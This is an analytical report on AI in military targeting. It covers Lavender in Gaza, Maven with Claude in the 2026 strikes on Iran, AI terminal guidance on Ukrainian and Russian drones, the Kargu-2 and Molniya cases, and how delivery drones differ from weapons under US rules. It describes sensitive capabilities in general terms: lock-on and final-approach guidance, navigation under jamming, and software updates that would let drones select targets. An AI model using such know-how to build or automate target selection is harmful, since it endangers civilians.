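The most serious claims come from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister outlet Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90 per cent of these people were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists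 without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

If one in ten was wrong across the whole list, it contained about 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The real number could well have been higher. The officers said that the army lowered the score required for inclusion on days when it ran short of targets. A lower score adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so it probably raises the share of mistakes. One source also said that the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Training on such records makes the program more likely to pick out other people with civilian jobs.

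The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement that the Guardian printed in full, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

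*Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) notes that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Still, the denial that Israel has any predictive tool is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which the military's own specialist described one. The claim that review took seconds rests only on the officers' accounts, but two of them defended the use of Lavender, which gives them less motive to exaggerate its faults. The military's reply mostly describes what its rules require, which does not show how closely officers followed them.

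### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command said American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity. In April the White House said they had struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools sifted through data in seconds and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot, RTÉ reported. In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike the 13,000 targets.

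Press reports went further. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) notes that The Washington Post connected the 1,000 targets with AI. In the press account that OODA Loop excerpted, three people familiar with Maven said it was providing targeting and ranking targets in real time. Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. OODA Loop's own summary credits Maven and Claude with finding and prioritising all 1,000 targets, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* refers to reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks.

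The evidence shows only that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in a day and used Maven, with Claude inside it, to help choose and rank targets. No official statement gives the number of targets that software found first. American and Israeli planners had presumably known about many of Iran's bases and air defences for years, so the software may have done more to rank these targets and assign weapons to them than to find them. Relying on old records also carries risks, and US officials have linked the strike on a school in Minab to outdated intelligence.

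CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure. Other armed forces, including those of China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain, also use AI in targeting. The scale and pace of its use in Iran appear to be new, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*.

### Why these systems do not count as autonomous weapons

Maven and Lavender do not engage targets, so they fall outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, agrees that the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons, because a person decides on each attack and carries it out separately. The UN group's working definition excludes them for the same reason.

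These definitions depend on who or what launches the attack and ignore much of what determines who dies. Suppose software picks 50 buildings out of 200,000 in a city, and an officer approves 45 of them. The officer has made a real decision about those 50, but the software ruled out the other 199,950, and its ranking may also have determined which of the 50 the officer saw first. The Harpy arguably counts as an autonomous weapon, although it attacks only types of radar that people have chosen. Lavender does not count as a weapon, yet if the officers' account is right, its scores largely determined which of Gaza's 2.3 million residents the army would consider bombing at home.

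An engineer could also take a recognition model from a headquarters computer and install it on a drone that fires by itself. The drone would then be an autonomous weapon, although the model would make the same mistakes as before. In September 2026, witnesses told a congressional human rights commission that AI can influence the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

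Existing policy relies mostly on the person using the AI. Directive 3000.09 does not cover the use of AI tools like Claude or how to test them, according to NOTUS. A defence official told the outlet that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible.

### Faster targeting and total harm

The first military argument for these systems is that armies collect more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. The Pentagon collects far more. Without software, nobody looks at most of it, including pictures that might show a launcher being loaded or children playing next to a target.

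Speed matters because many targets move. A launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so a commander who gets its coordinates an hour later will hit an empty field. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* cites the need for rapid decisions and the growing volume of data as reasons to invest in AI as well as weapons.

Decision-support systems might also reduce mistakes. Maven can show friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map as the target, so an officer is less likely to overlook them. Software also does not get tired or seek revenge. A senior Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, but there is little evidence yet that these systems reduce mistakes. CSIS says that Maven can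 speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the gains it reports are in speed and staffing.

Total harm to civilians can rise even if each strike becomes more accurate. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a week, and 10 of them hit civilians by mistake. With better software, it carries out 1,000 strikes a week and halves the error rate to 5 per cent, so 50 strikes a week now hit civilians by mistake. If the number of strikes goes up tenfold, the error rate has to fall by more than 90 per cent for fewer strikes to hit civilians by mistake. Strikes on the right target can also kill bystanders, and those deaths increase with the number of strikes.

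The main reply is that striking more targets early could save lives overall if it ends a war in a month instead of a year, and that destroying a launcher protects whoever it was about to hit. The war with Iran is a poor example of this so far. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

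Accuracy may also depend on the number of strikes. An army usually attacks the clearest and most valuable targets first. If it keeps up the pace after those run out, it has to accept weaker evidence or less important targets, as the Israeli officers said their army did with Lavender. An error rate measured in the first week of a war may therefore understate the rate in later weeks.

Records of actual harm would be the best test, but they are scarce. Shabibi's investigation found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived in Somalia, and no evidence that the software had reduced it. More strikes or looser rules could also have caused the increase, so the finding does not prove that Maven did. The military keeps secret how many of its strikes the algorithms assisted, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest.

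Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that no one challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make such errors faster. Lewis added that armed forces could ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm, but rarely do.

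## How much of an attack can an armed drone carry out alone?

Maven's part in an attack ends before the weapon is launched. In Ukraine, both armies also put recognition software on the weapon itself, which is often a small, cheap drone that explodes on impact. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers by radio all the way to the target.

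### From take-off to impact

Suppose a crew sends a drone after a supply truck somewhere along the edge of a wood 15 kilometres away. The crew can leave much of the flight there to software. If the enemy jams or fakes satellite navigation signals, the drone's camera can pick out roads, rivers and the shape of the land. Its computer compares these with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position, according to the Ukrainian government's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The Tomahawk missile navigated in a similar way.

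The next step is to find the truck. A pilot can look for it on the video, or software can scan the picture and draw a box around anything that resembles a military vehicle. As with the vehicle near Barisha, a correct label doesn't show who is inside.

The next step is lock-on, in which the pilot marks the truck on the screen and the software follows it from one video frame to the next. In the final approach the software also steers, keeping the truck in the middle of the picture until the drone hits it. Litnarovych, citing the British outlet Forces News, reports in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* that Ukrainian drones use machine vision this way over the last several hundred metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds.

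Recognition and lock-on are easy to confuse because both use the drone's camera and computer, but lock-on software can follow an object without identifying it. If the pilot marks a bus instead of a truck by mistake, the software will follow the bus just as well.

Ukrainian developers say that most of what they have so far helps with separate tasks. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" listed tracking, assisted navigation, final guidance and target locking, and called this "task-level autonomy". The Ukrainian news agency UNN concluded in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration, and human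 oversight as still critical in decisions to engage.

A drone that can label trucks and follow a truck could also follow the first one it labels, without a pilot choosing it. It is harder for the drone to choose the right target among wrecks, decoys, friendly vehicles and civilians, where a pilot can now often see that something is wrong.

### What jamming does to a remotely piloted drone

A pilot needs a radio link that carries video from the drone and commands back to it. Jamming blocks the link with radio noise. If that happens ten seconds before impact, the pilot can no longer steer, and an ordinary drone will probably miss or crash. A drone that has already locked on to a target can finish the attack, because it uses its own camera to follow the target.

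After a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, a Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Reuters, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it" (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

Armies therefore have a strong reason to automate the last seconds of an attack, even if they do not want a machine to choose whom to kill. In the example, the pilot saw the truck and decided to attack it, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the US definition. But once the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack. The drone will carry on even if the driver climbs out with raised hands or a school bus pulls up alongside. Soldiers already accept this loss of control with artillery shells and fire-and-forget missiles, and with the drone it usually lasts for seconds.

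Lock-on works only if the pilot can see the target before the link breaks. If the enemy jams everything within five kilometres of the wood, the pilot cannot see the truck to mark it. The army can then leave the truck alone, find a link that the enemy cannot jam, or let the drone choose a target by itself.

Armies have worked hard on better links between pilots and drones. Crews hop between radio frequencies, and some drones trail a thin optical cable, which keeps the pilot in charge but limits the drone's range. Jamming is therefore a very good reason for final-approach guidance and a weaker one for letting drones select targets, though the second reason could become stronger. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the use of AI-guided drones is growing and that jamming may be losing its effect. If an army's jammers no longer work near the target, it has a reason to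 jam further out, where the pilot has not yet found a target.

### How common is final-approach guidance, and does it work?

In late 2024 Ukraine was using dozens of home-made AI systems to help drones reach their targets, but only a small part of its fleet had them, according to Reuters reporting in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine had bought an estimated 10,000 drones with AI guidance, roughly 0.5 per cent of its purchases, but cautioned that the real number might be much higher. She thought the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have such guidance.

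AI guidance then reached large numbers of short-range "first-person-view" drones in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. A pilot flies a first-person-view drone by watching live video from it. The newsletter's account does not establish whether Ukraine reached its goal of half. Russia has similar weapons. Its developers announced in May 2025 that they had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*.

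There is much less evidence on hit rates. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Breaking Defense reported that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit as the remote-controlled models then in use. These claims are hard to reconcile, because tripling any hit rate above a third gives more than 100 per cent. If Breaking Defense's figure is right, manually controlled drones were probably hitting less often than most of the official's range suggests.

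Breaking Defense also wrote that the planned expansion would increase killing power twelve-fold, but its own figures do not support this. If half the drones are three to four times as likely to hit and the total stays at two million, hits rise by a factor of about 2 to 2.5. That would still be a very large gain in a war where, by some estimates, Ukraine was already using around 10,000 drones a month.

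A fair comparison would require crews to fly drones with and without guidance at the same targets under the same jamming. In combat, crews choose which drone to use and may save the guided ones for the hardest targets to reach, which would make guidance look less effective than it is. But officials and manufacturers have reasons to promote it. Guidance very likely helps where jamming is heavy, though I would not put much weight on any particular estimate of how many times more effective it makes a drone. Hit rates also measure only whether drones hit what their pilots marked, and the pilots might have marked the wrong thing.

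### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that drones have hunted people by themselves concerns Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the Turkish-backed government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It called some of these drones lethal autonomous weapons systems and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, as an example. According to the passage reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" and so had a "fire, forget and find" capability.

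Headlines such as Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) soon followed, but the panel's wording supports a weaker claim. It described what the Kargu-2 could do, but a pilot can also fly the drone by hand (KPBS, 2021), and the passage does not establish which mode was used near Tripoli. Its sentence about the convoys joins ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons with "or", so readers cannot tell which kind attacked whom. "Remotely engaged" sounds more like a drone with a pilot. A drone that had locked on to a truck would also not need a data link, although "find" does suggest that the weapon could look for targets.

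It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The panel wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but it attributed these to both kinds of drone together. Axios thought the panel implied that people had probably died, while Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel did not say whether anyone had. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* calls the incident a "possible use" of autonomous weapons, which still seems right.

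### Have drones chosen their own targets since then?

In a claim that surfaced in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single test near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line, cut their link to the operators and switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which software was supposed to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

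The inference that the drones killed the soldiers is weak. Both armies were fighting hard over Chasiv Yar, so artillery or an ordinary drone could have killed them. The drones had also cut the link that would have carried video of the attack. The claim comes from one person, who sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

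Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The article adds that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception. This cannot be literally true, because the Ukrainian government itself describes drones switching to autonomous control for the final approach. Perhaps the ban covers the decision to attack but not the steering.

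The evidence is much better for an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the findings of a New York Times investigation. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators also found small civilian Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city held unencrypted data, which Ukrainian experts said included terrain images for navigation and code that showed what types of target the software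 had learned to recognise.

They concluded from this that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and then choose its final target, such as a propane tank, by itself. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching a tank, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

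Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that their photographs showed its computer, but the article did not show the drone that killed the three people. Still, if that drone had no antenna, nobody was flying it at the end. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

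It is less clear whether the drone was "fully autonomous", as Meduza called it in its headline. People chose the petrol station. If the drone could only select a tank at that station, it was more like an anti-ship missile steering for a particular part of the hull, and a lawyer applying the US definition might call it semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked anything resembling a propane tank along the way, it was an autonomous weapon. The answer depends on how large an area the software was set to search, which the published evidence doesn't establish.

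The case also provides little evidence about how well software selects targets, because the drone didn't hit anything it was searching for. Three people died because Russian operators sent a drone carrying explosives to a petrol station in a city and its steering failed. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building or noticed the people, or might have hit the station as planned and killed more people.

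There may well have been other cases, such as the reported Ukrainian strikes inside Russia in June 2025. Meduza writes that armies had until then used machine vision *at scale* only after an operator had chosen the target, which does not rule out smaller exceptions. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. As of August 2026, there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

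### Several drones at once

Strictly speaking, the drones in a swarm exchange information and divide up the work, so that five of them do not all attack the same truck, but people often call any large group of drones a swarm. The drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia were not transmitting, so they cannot have coordinated by radio and were probably each following their own programme. Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones near Chasiv Yar a small swarm, but its account shows only that they cut their link to the operators. Neither case is good evidence that a coordinated swarm has worked in combat.

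Jamming can disrupt a pilot's commands, which pushes armies to make each drone more independent. It also makes swarms harder to build, because it can disrupt the messages drones use to work together.

Swarms would also reduce the operator's role where nobody is jamming. If one operator has to approve targets for ten drones within the same minute, the operator has an average of six seconds for each. The army can add operators, which reduces the saving in personnel, or let the operator approve a group of targets or an area instead of each target.

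### What governments are planning

In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the American military's scattered drone work together under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth cited Ukraine as a lesson in adapting quickly. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each armed service will set up its own component.

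The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must pass legislation to create it in full, though according to the memo the defence secretary can delegate existing powers in the meantime. Despite the command's name, its mission statement in the memo is mostly about building large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons quickly. It does not mention letting them select targets, so the plan is better evidence of a US desire for many more drones than of a desire to remove their operators.

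Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia lags in the most advanced general AI models but has invested heavily in narrow military uses. The drone in Zaporizhzhia fits that argument, since it only needed to recognise a few kinds of object. In Ukraine, Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots". *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) says the war is accelerating a race towards drones that select and engage targets without human intervention.

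China's intentions are harder to judge. Small Wars Journal groups it with the United States and Russia as powers that tend to resist new binding rules in order to stay flexible and keep a military advantage. That is weak evidence about Chinese weapons, because a government can want to keep its options open without having built any weapons that the rules would restrict.

These plans matter partly because software can change faster than equipment. Small Wars Journal points out that militaries write rules for a weapon, buy it and maintain it on the assumption that it will stay much the same, but a software update a week later could greatly expand what it can do. A drone with final-approach guidance already has a camera and a computer that can follow a target. If that computer is powerful enough, an army could let the drone select its own targets just by changing its software.

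## When does a package-delivery drone become a weapon system?

Much of what a drone's software does on the way to an attack is not specific to attacking. Delivery companies in the United States make thousands of flights a day with drones that find their own way to an address, release a load and fly home. Armies use cargo drones to bring soldiers food and ammunition. A drone that can deliver a parcel could in principle deliver a bomb, so governments need a way to decide when a delivery drone has become a weapon.

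### The same flight with a different load

Amazon's delivery drone, the MK30, takes off vertically on six propellers and carries up to 5 pounds to addresses within about 7.5 miles. It drops the package from about 13 feet, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Wing, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses lighter drones that hover about 23 feet up and lower the package on a tether, according to DroneXL's *Wing* (2026). The table compares a delivery flight like these with an attack by an armed drone.

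| Function | Parcel flight | Weapon flight | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | Software plans a path that avoids other drones and known obstacles | Staff or software plan a path that avoids air defences | Mostly |
| Obstacle avoidance | Sensors and maps help the drone miss cables, cranes and aircraft | Sensors and maps help the drone miss trees, cables and buildings | Mostly |
| Recognising the drop point | The drone finds an address that the customer supplied | The drone finds a target that may move, hide or resemble something else | Partly |
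| Releasing the load | The parcel should reach the ground without hurting anyone | The munition should destroy or kill | Only the mechanics |
| Aborting | The drone returns or lands in a clear spot | The drone breaks off, if someone can still tell it to or its software has a rule for doing so | Partly |
| Deciding whether the person or object there may lawfully be harmed | Nobody has to decide this | Somebody has to decide this for every attack | No |

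A delivery flight and an attack flight are most alike in the middle and differ more as the drone approaches its destination. A customer wants the drone to find the house, whereas an enemy hides the launcher being targeted, moves it and puts a decoy in its place.

A delivery drone should keep hold of its parcel if a child is standing on the lawn, and no further judgement is needed. In an attack, a person at the destination may be a reason to hold fire or may be the intended target, and the drone's camera may record the same image in both cases. Somebody has to apply the duties of distinction and proportionality to that person. Delivery companies have no equivalent task because they count any injury as a failure. Wing says it has completed more than a million deliveries, which is useful evidence about automated navigation but not about whether software can identify the people an army may lawfully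 attack.

Stopping is also much easier when a drone carries a parcel. When the MK30 meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or other air traffic, it can begin what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which it switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test of this procedure in which Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flew a second drone above the MK30. The test ended in a collision that badly damaged the aircraft. Still, the engineers know that the drone should abandon a delivery when conditions are uncertain, because the company loses only that delivery. If a weapon abandons its attack, the launcher it was chasing may fire on a town, and the drone has to come down somewhere with its explosive on board.

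### How many drones can one person watch?

Wing says its remote operations centres are much like air traffic control. Its pilots oversee many flights at once across whole service areas, while software plans routes, runs health checks and responds to problems. The company says individual flights "do not require human interaction".

Pilots at Flytrex, a competitor that delivers food around Dallas, each watch up to ten drones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a profile in MIT Technology Review. They do not steer the drones, but Flytrex trains them to take over. One pilot recalled bringing a drone back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. Software keeps rival fleets apart by sharing their coordinates. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a company announcement published by sUAS News, reports nearly 10,000 Flytrex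 flights a month that overlapped with other operators' flights.

The number of drones one pilot may fly depends on the surroundings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, historically allowed each pilot one drone when it granted waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that one pilot had been approved to run four drones made by Skydio, which supplies police forces, and that the FAA's main question had been workload. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) let one Wing pilot operate up to 50 drones that summer, but only where the company kept out everyone who was not taking part. Each drone also needed an independent system for ending the flight safely, and the waiver did not cover deliveries to the public. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, also requires specific approval before one pilot can fly several drones,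 and the assessment takes several months, according to its page *Flying multiple drones at once*.

In weapons-policy terms, the Flytrex pilot is "on the loop". One person can plausibly watch ten drones because the deliveries don't need that person's approval. Suppose each trip takes ten minutes and one trip in 200 needs help. Ten drones make 60 trips an hour, so the pilot has to step in about once every three hours and twenty minutes. If the pilot had to approve every release, they would have to make a decision every minute. An army that cites civilian fleets as proof that one soldier can supervise ten armed drones would therefore be comparing two different jobs, unless it plans to let the drones attack without approval.

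The average is also misleading when one cause affects many drones. A gust front could reach all ten within a minute, and the pilot would have about as little time for each drone as an operator approving a swarm's targets has for each target. The delivery drones have a safe default in the meantime, which is to land.

### What the rules require

Most commercial drones need an individual waiver under the FAA's Part 107 rules to fly beyond the operator's line of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. A company that wants to deliver packages that way needs an exemption or waiver and an air carrier certificate under Part 135, which was written for small airlines, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* counted seven drone operators with such certificates.

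The FAA proposed a more general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. It would require drones to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Congress gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to finish the rule, but the text was still under review on 3 December, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Under the proposal, a small crewed plane that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a delivery drone in some areas. The FAA reopened public comments on that point in January, and Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

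Drone delivery traffic is growing. Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, and it plans to serve nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026 (Gil, 2026, *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*). Zipline, which delivers for Walmart, has asked to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson alone (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). At that volume, even one crash per million flights would mean a crash about every eight days.

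### Two pairs of crashes

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. An MK30 drone cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet while landing, and four minutes later a second one did the same at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The NTSB found that the probable cause was an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to the loss of power, according to the copy of its record for one of the crashes in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

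Bloomberg reported that Amazon had removed the metal prongs that earlier models used to confirm they had landed. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had since added several sensor inputs to guard against false readings, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. Press accounts also said light rain had confused the sensors, but FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The NTSB identified the software as the main problem. A supervisor could have done very little, because an object dropped from 217 feet reaches the ground in about four seconds.

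The next pair of crashes happened during commercial service. On 1 October 2025, Amazon's ground crew in Tolleson, Arizona, scanned the area from a rooftop at 6.58 a.m. and found no obstacles. A building crew put up a mobile crane between 7.30 and 8.00. At 9.49 an MK30 flying its planned route at about 200 feet hit the crane's boom, and a second MK30 hit it while the crane operator was looking into the first collision. Nobody was hurt, although a battery caught fire. The NTSB's factual record, which NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, does not state a probable cause. By the time of the crashes, the morning's scan was out of date and the next was not due until about midday. The drones' sensors also failed to prevent either collision.

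The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same crane within minutes suggested "a systemic problem". Identical drones with the same software and maps tend to make the same mistake. One person supervising ten drones is therefore a poor safeguard against a fault they all share, though a reasonable one when a single drone fails by itself.

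Armed drones with out-of-date information would have the same weakness. If a planner checks a road at seven and a bus stops there at eight, every drone in a group might attack the bus. The delivery company can ground its fleet after the first crash and lose only an afternoon's business, but an army in battle may not notice the first mistake and has much stronger reasons to keep its drones flying.

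### Cargo drones in war

The US Marine Corps began flying an unmanned version of the K-MAX cargo helicopter in Afghanistan in December 2011. It carried supplies slung beneath it to remote bases, following routes that operators had planned and could change during the flight. By the time it left Afghanistan in 2014, it had moved more than 4.5 million pounds of cargo. Its main attraction was that it could deliver supplies without a truck convoy on roads where insurgents buried bombs.

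The Marines have since adopted much smaller resupply drones. One, the TRV-150, is an electric multicopter that can carry up to 150 pounds about nine miles. A unit can use it to send water or ammunition to a few soldiers on a hill without risking a helicopter crew.

In these roles, the K-MAX and the TRV-150 do the same job as a parcel drone under worse conditions. Both can carry ammunition without being weapons. A drone that brings forty mortar shells to a mortar crew carries more explosive than one that drops a single bomb, but the shells are cargo until the crew chooses a target and fires them.

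Ukrainian units use heavy multicopter drones such as the Vampire, which Russian soldiers call Baba Yaga, to drop bombs on Russian positions at night. They use the same drones to carry food, water and ammunition to soldiers at the front, because Russian drones often destroy vehicles that try to reach them.

This makes it hard to regulate drones by type. An inspector who counted the Vampires in a warehouse would not learn how many were bombers, because that number might change from one evening to the next. Banning the type would also stop the deliveries. It makes more sense to regulate what a drone is carrying and what its crew intends to do with it, although both are much harder for outsiders to check than the aircraft's size or range.

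It also endangers drones with no military purpose. Soldiers who hear a heavy multicopter in the dark cannot easily tell whether it is carrying a bomb, and they may die if they wait to find out. The distinction often makes little difference to them, because they may lawfully shoot at an enemy drone that carries ammunition, but it matters a great deal to an aid organisation that wants to fly medicine to a town near the front.

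### Where the Pentagon's directive begins to apply

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not apply to unarmed platforms, even fully autonomous ones, or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. An unmanned K-MAX cargo helicopter that chose its own route, found a landing zone and put down its load without any help would therefore fall outside the policy. The exclusion makes sense because the Department of Defense wrote the directive to reduce unintended attacks, and landing cargo in the wrong place is not an attack.

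A cargo drone loses the exclusion when it becomes part of a weapon system. The directive takes its definition of that term from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes a weapon and the related equipment, people and means of delivery it needs. If a unit arms a cargo drone to attack a trench, the aircraft is the means of delivery, even if a factory built it to carry groceries or it carried water the day before.

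An armed drone is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the particular bunker it bombs, and autonomous if it looks for bunkers itself and attacks any it finds. The route-planning software could be identical in both cases, so improving a delivery drone's navigation does not move it towards the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

The directive's glossary does not define "armed", so it is less clear when a platform stops being unarmed. A drone carrying a bomb for an attack is plainly armed, unlike one carrying crates of rifle ammunition to a friendly platoon. A scout drone that finds a tank and sends its position to a gun crew is a harder case. Although the scout is unarmed, it arguably belongs to a weapon system if engineers have built it into the gun's targeting system. Otherwise the directive does not cover it, just as it does not cover Maven.

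The directive also applies only to the US Department of Defense. Delivery companies, foreign armies and criminals do not have to follow it, so other rules must cover armed drones in civilian hands.

### Arming and exporting civilian drones

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits people from operating a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA authorises it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $25,000. The FAA's rules for small drones also forbid dropping an object in a way that creates an undue hazard to people or property. The European Union is stricter about its lowest-risk category of drone flights, in which operators may not drop anything or carry dangerous goods.

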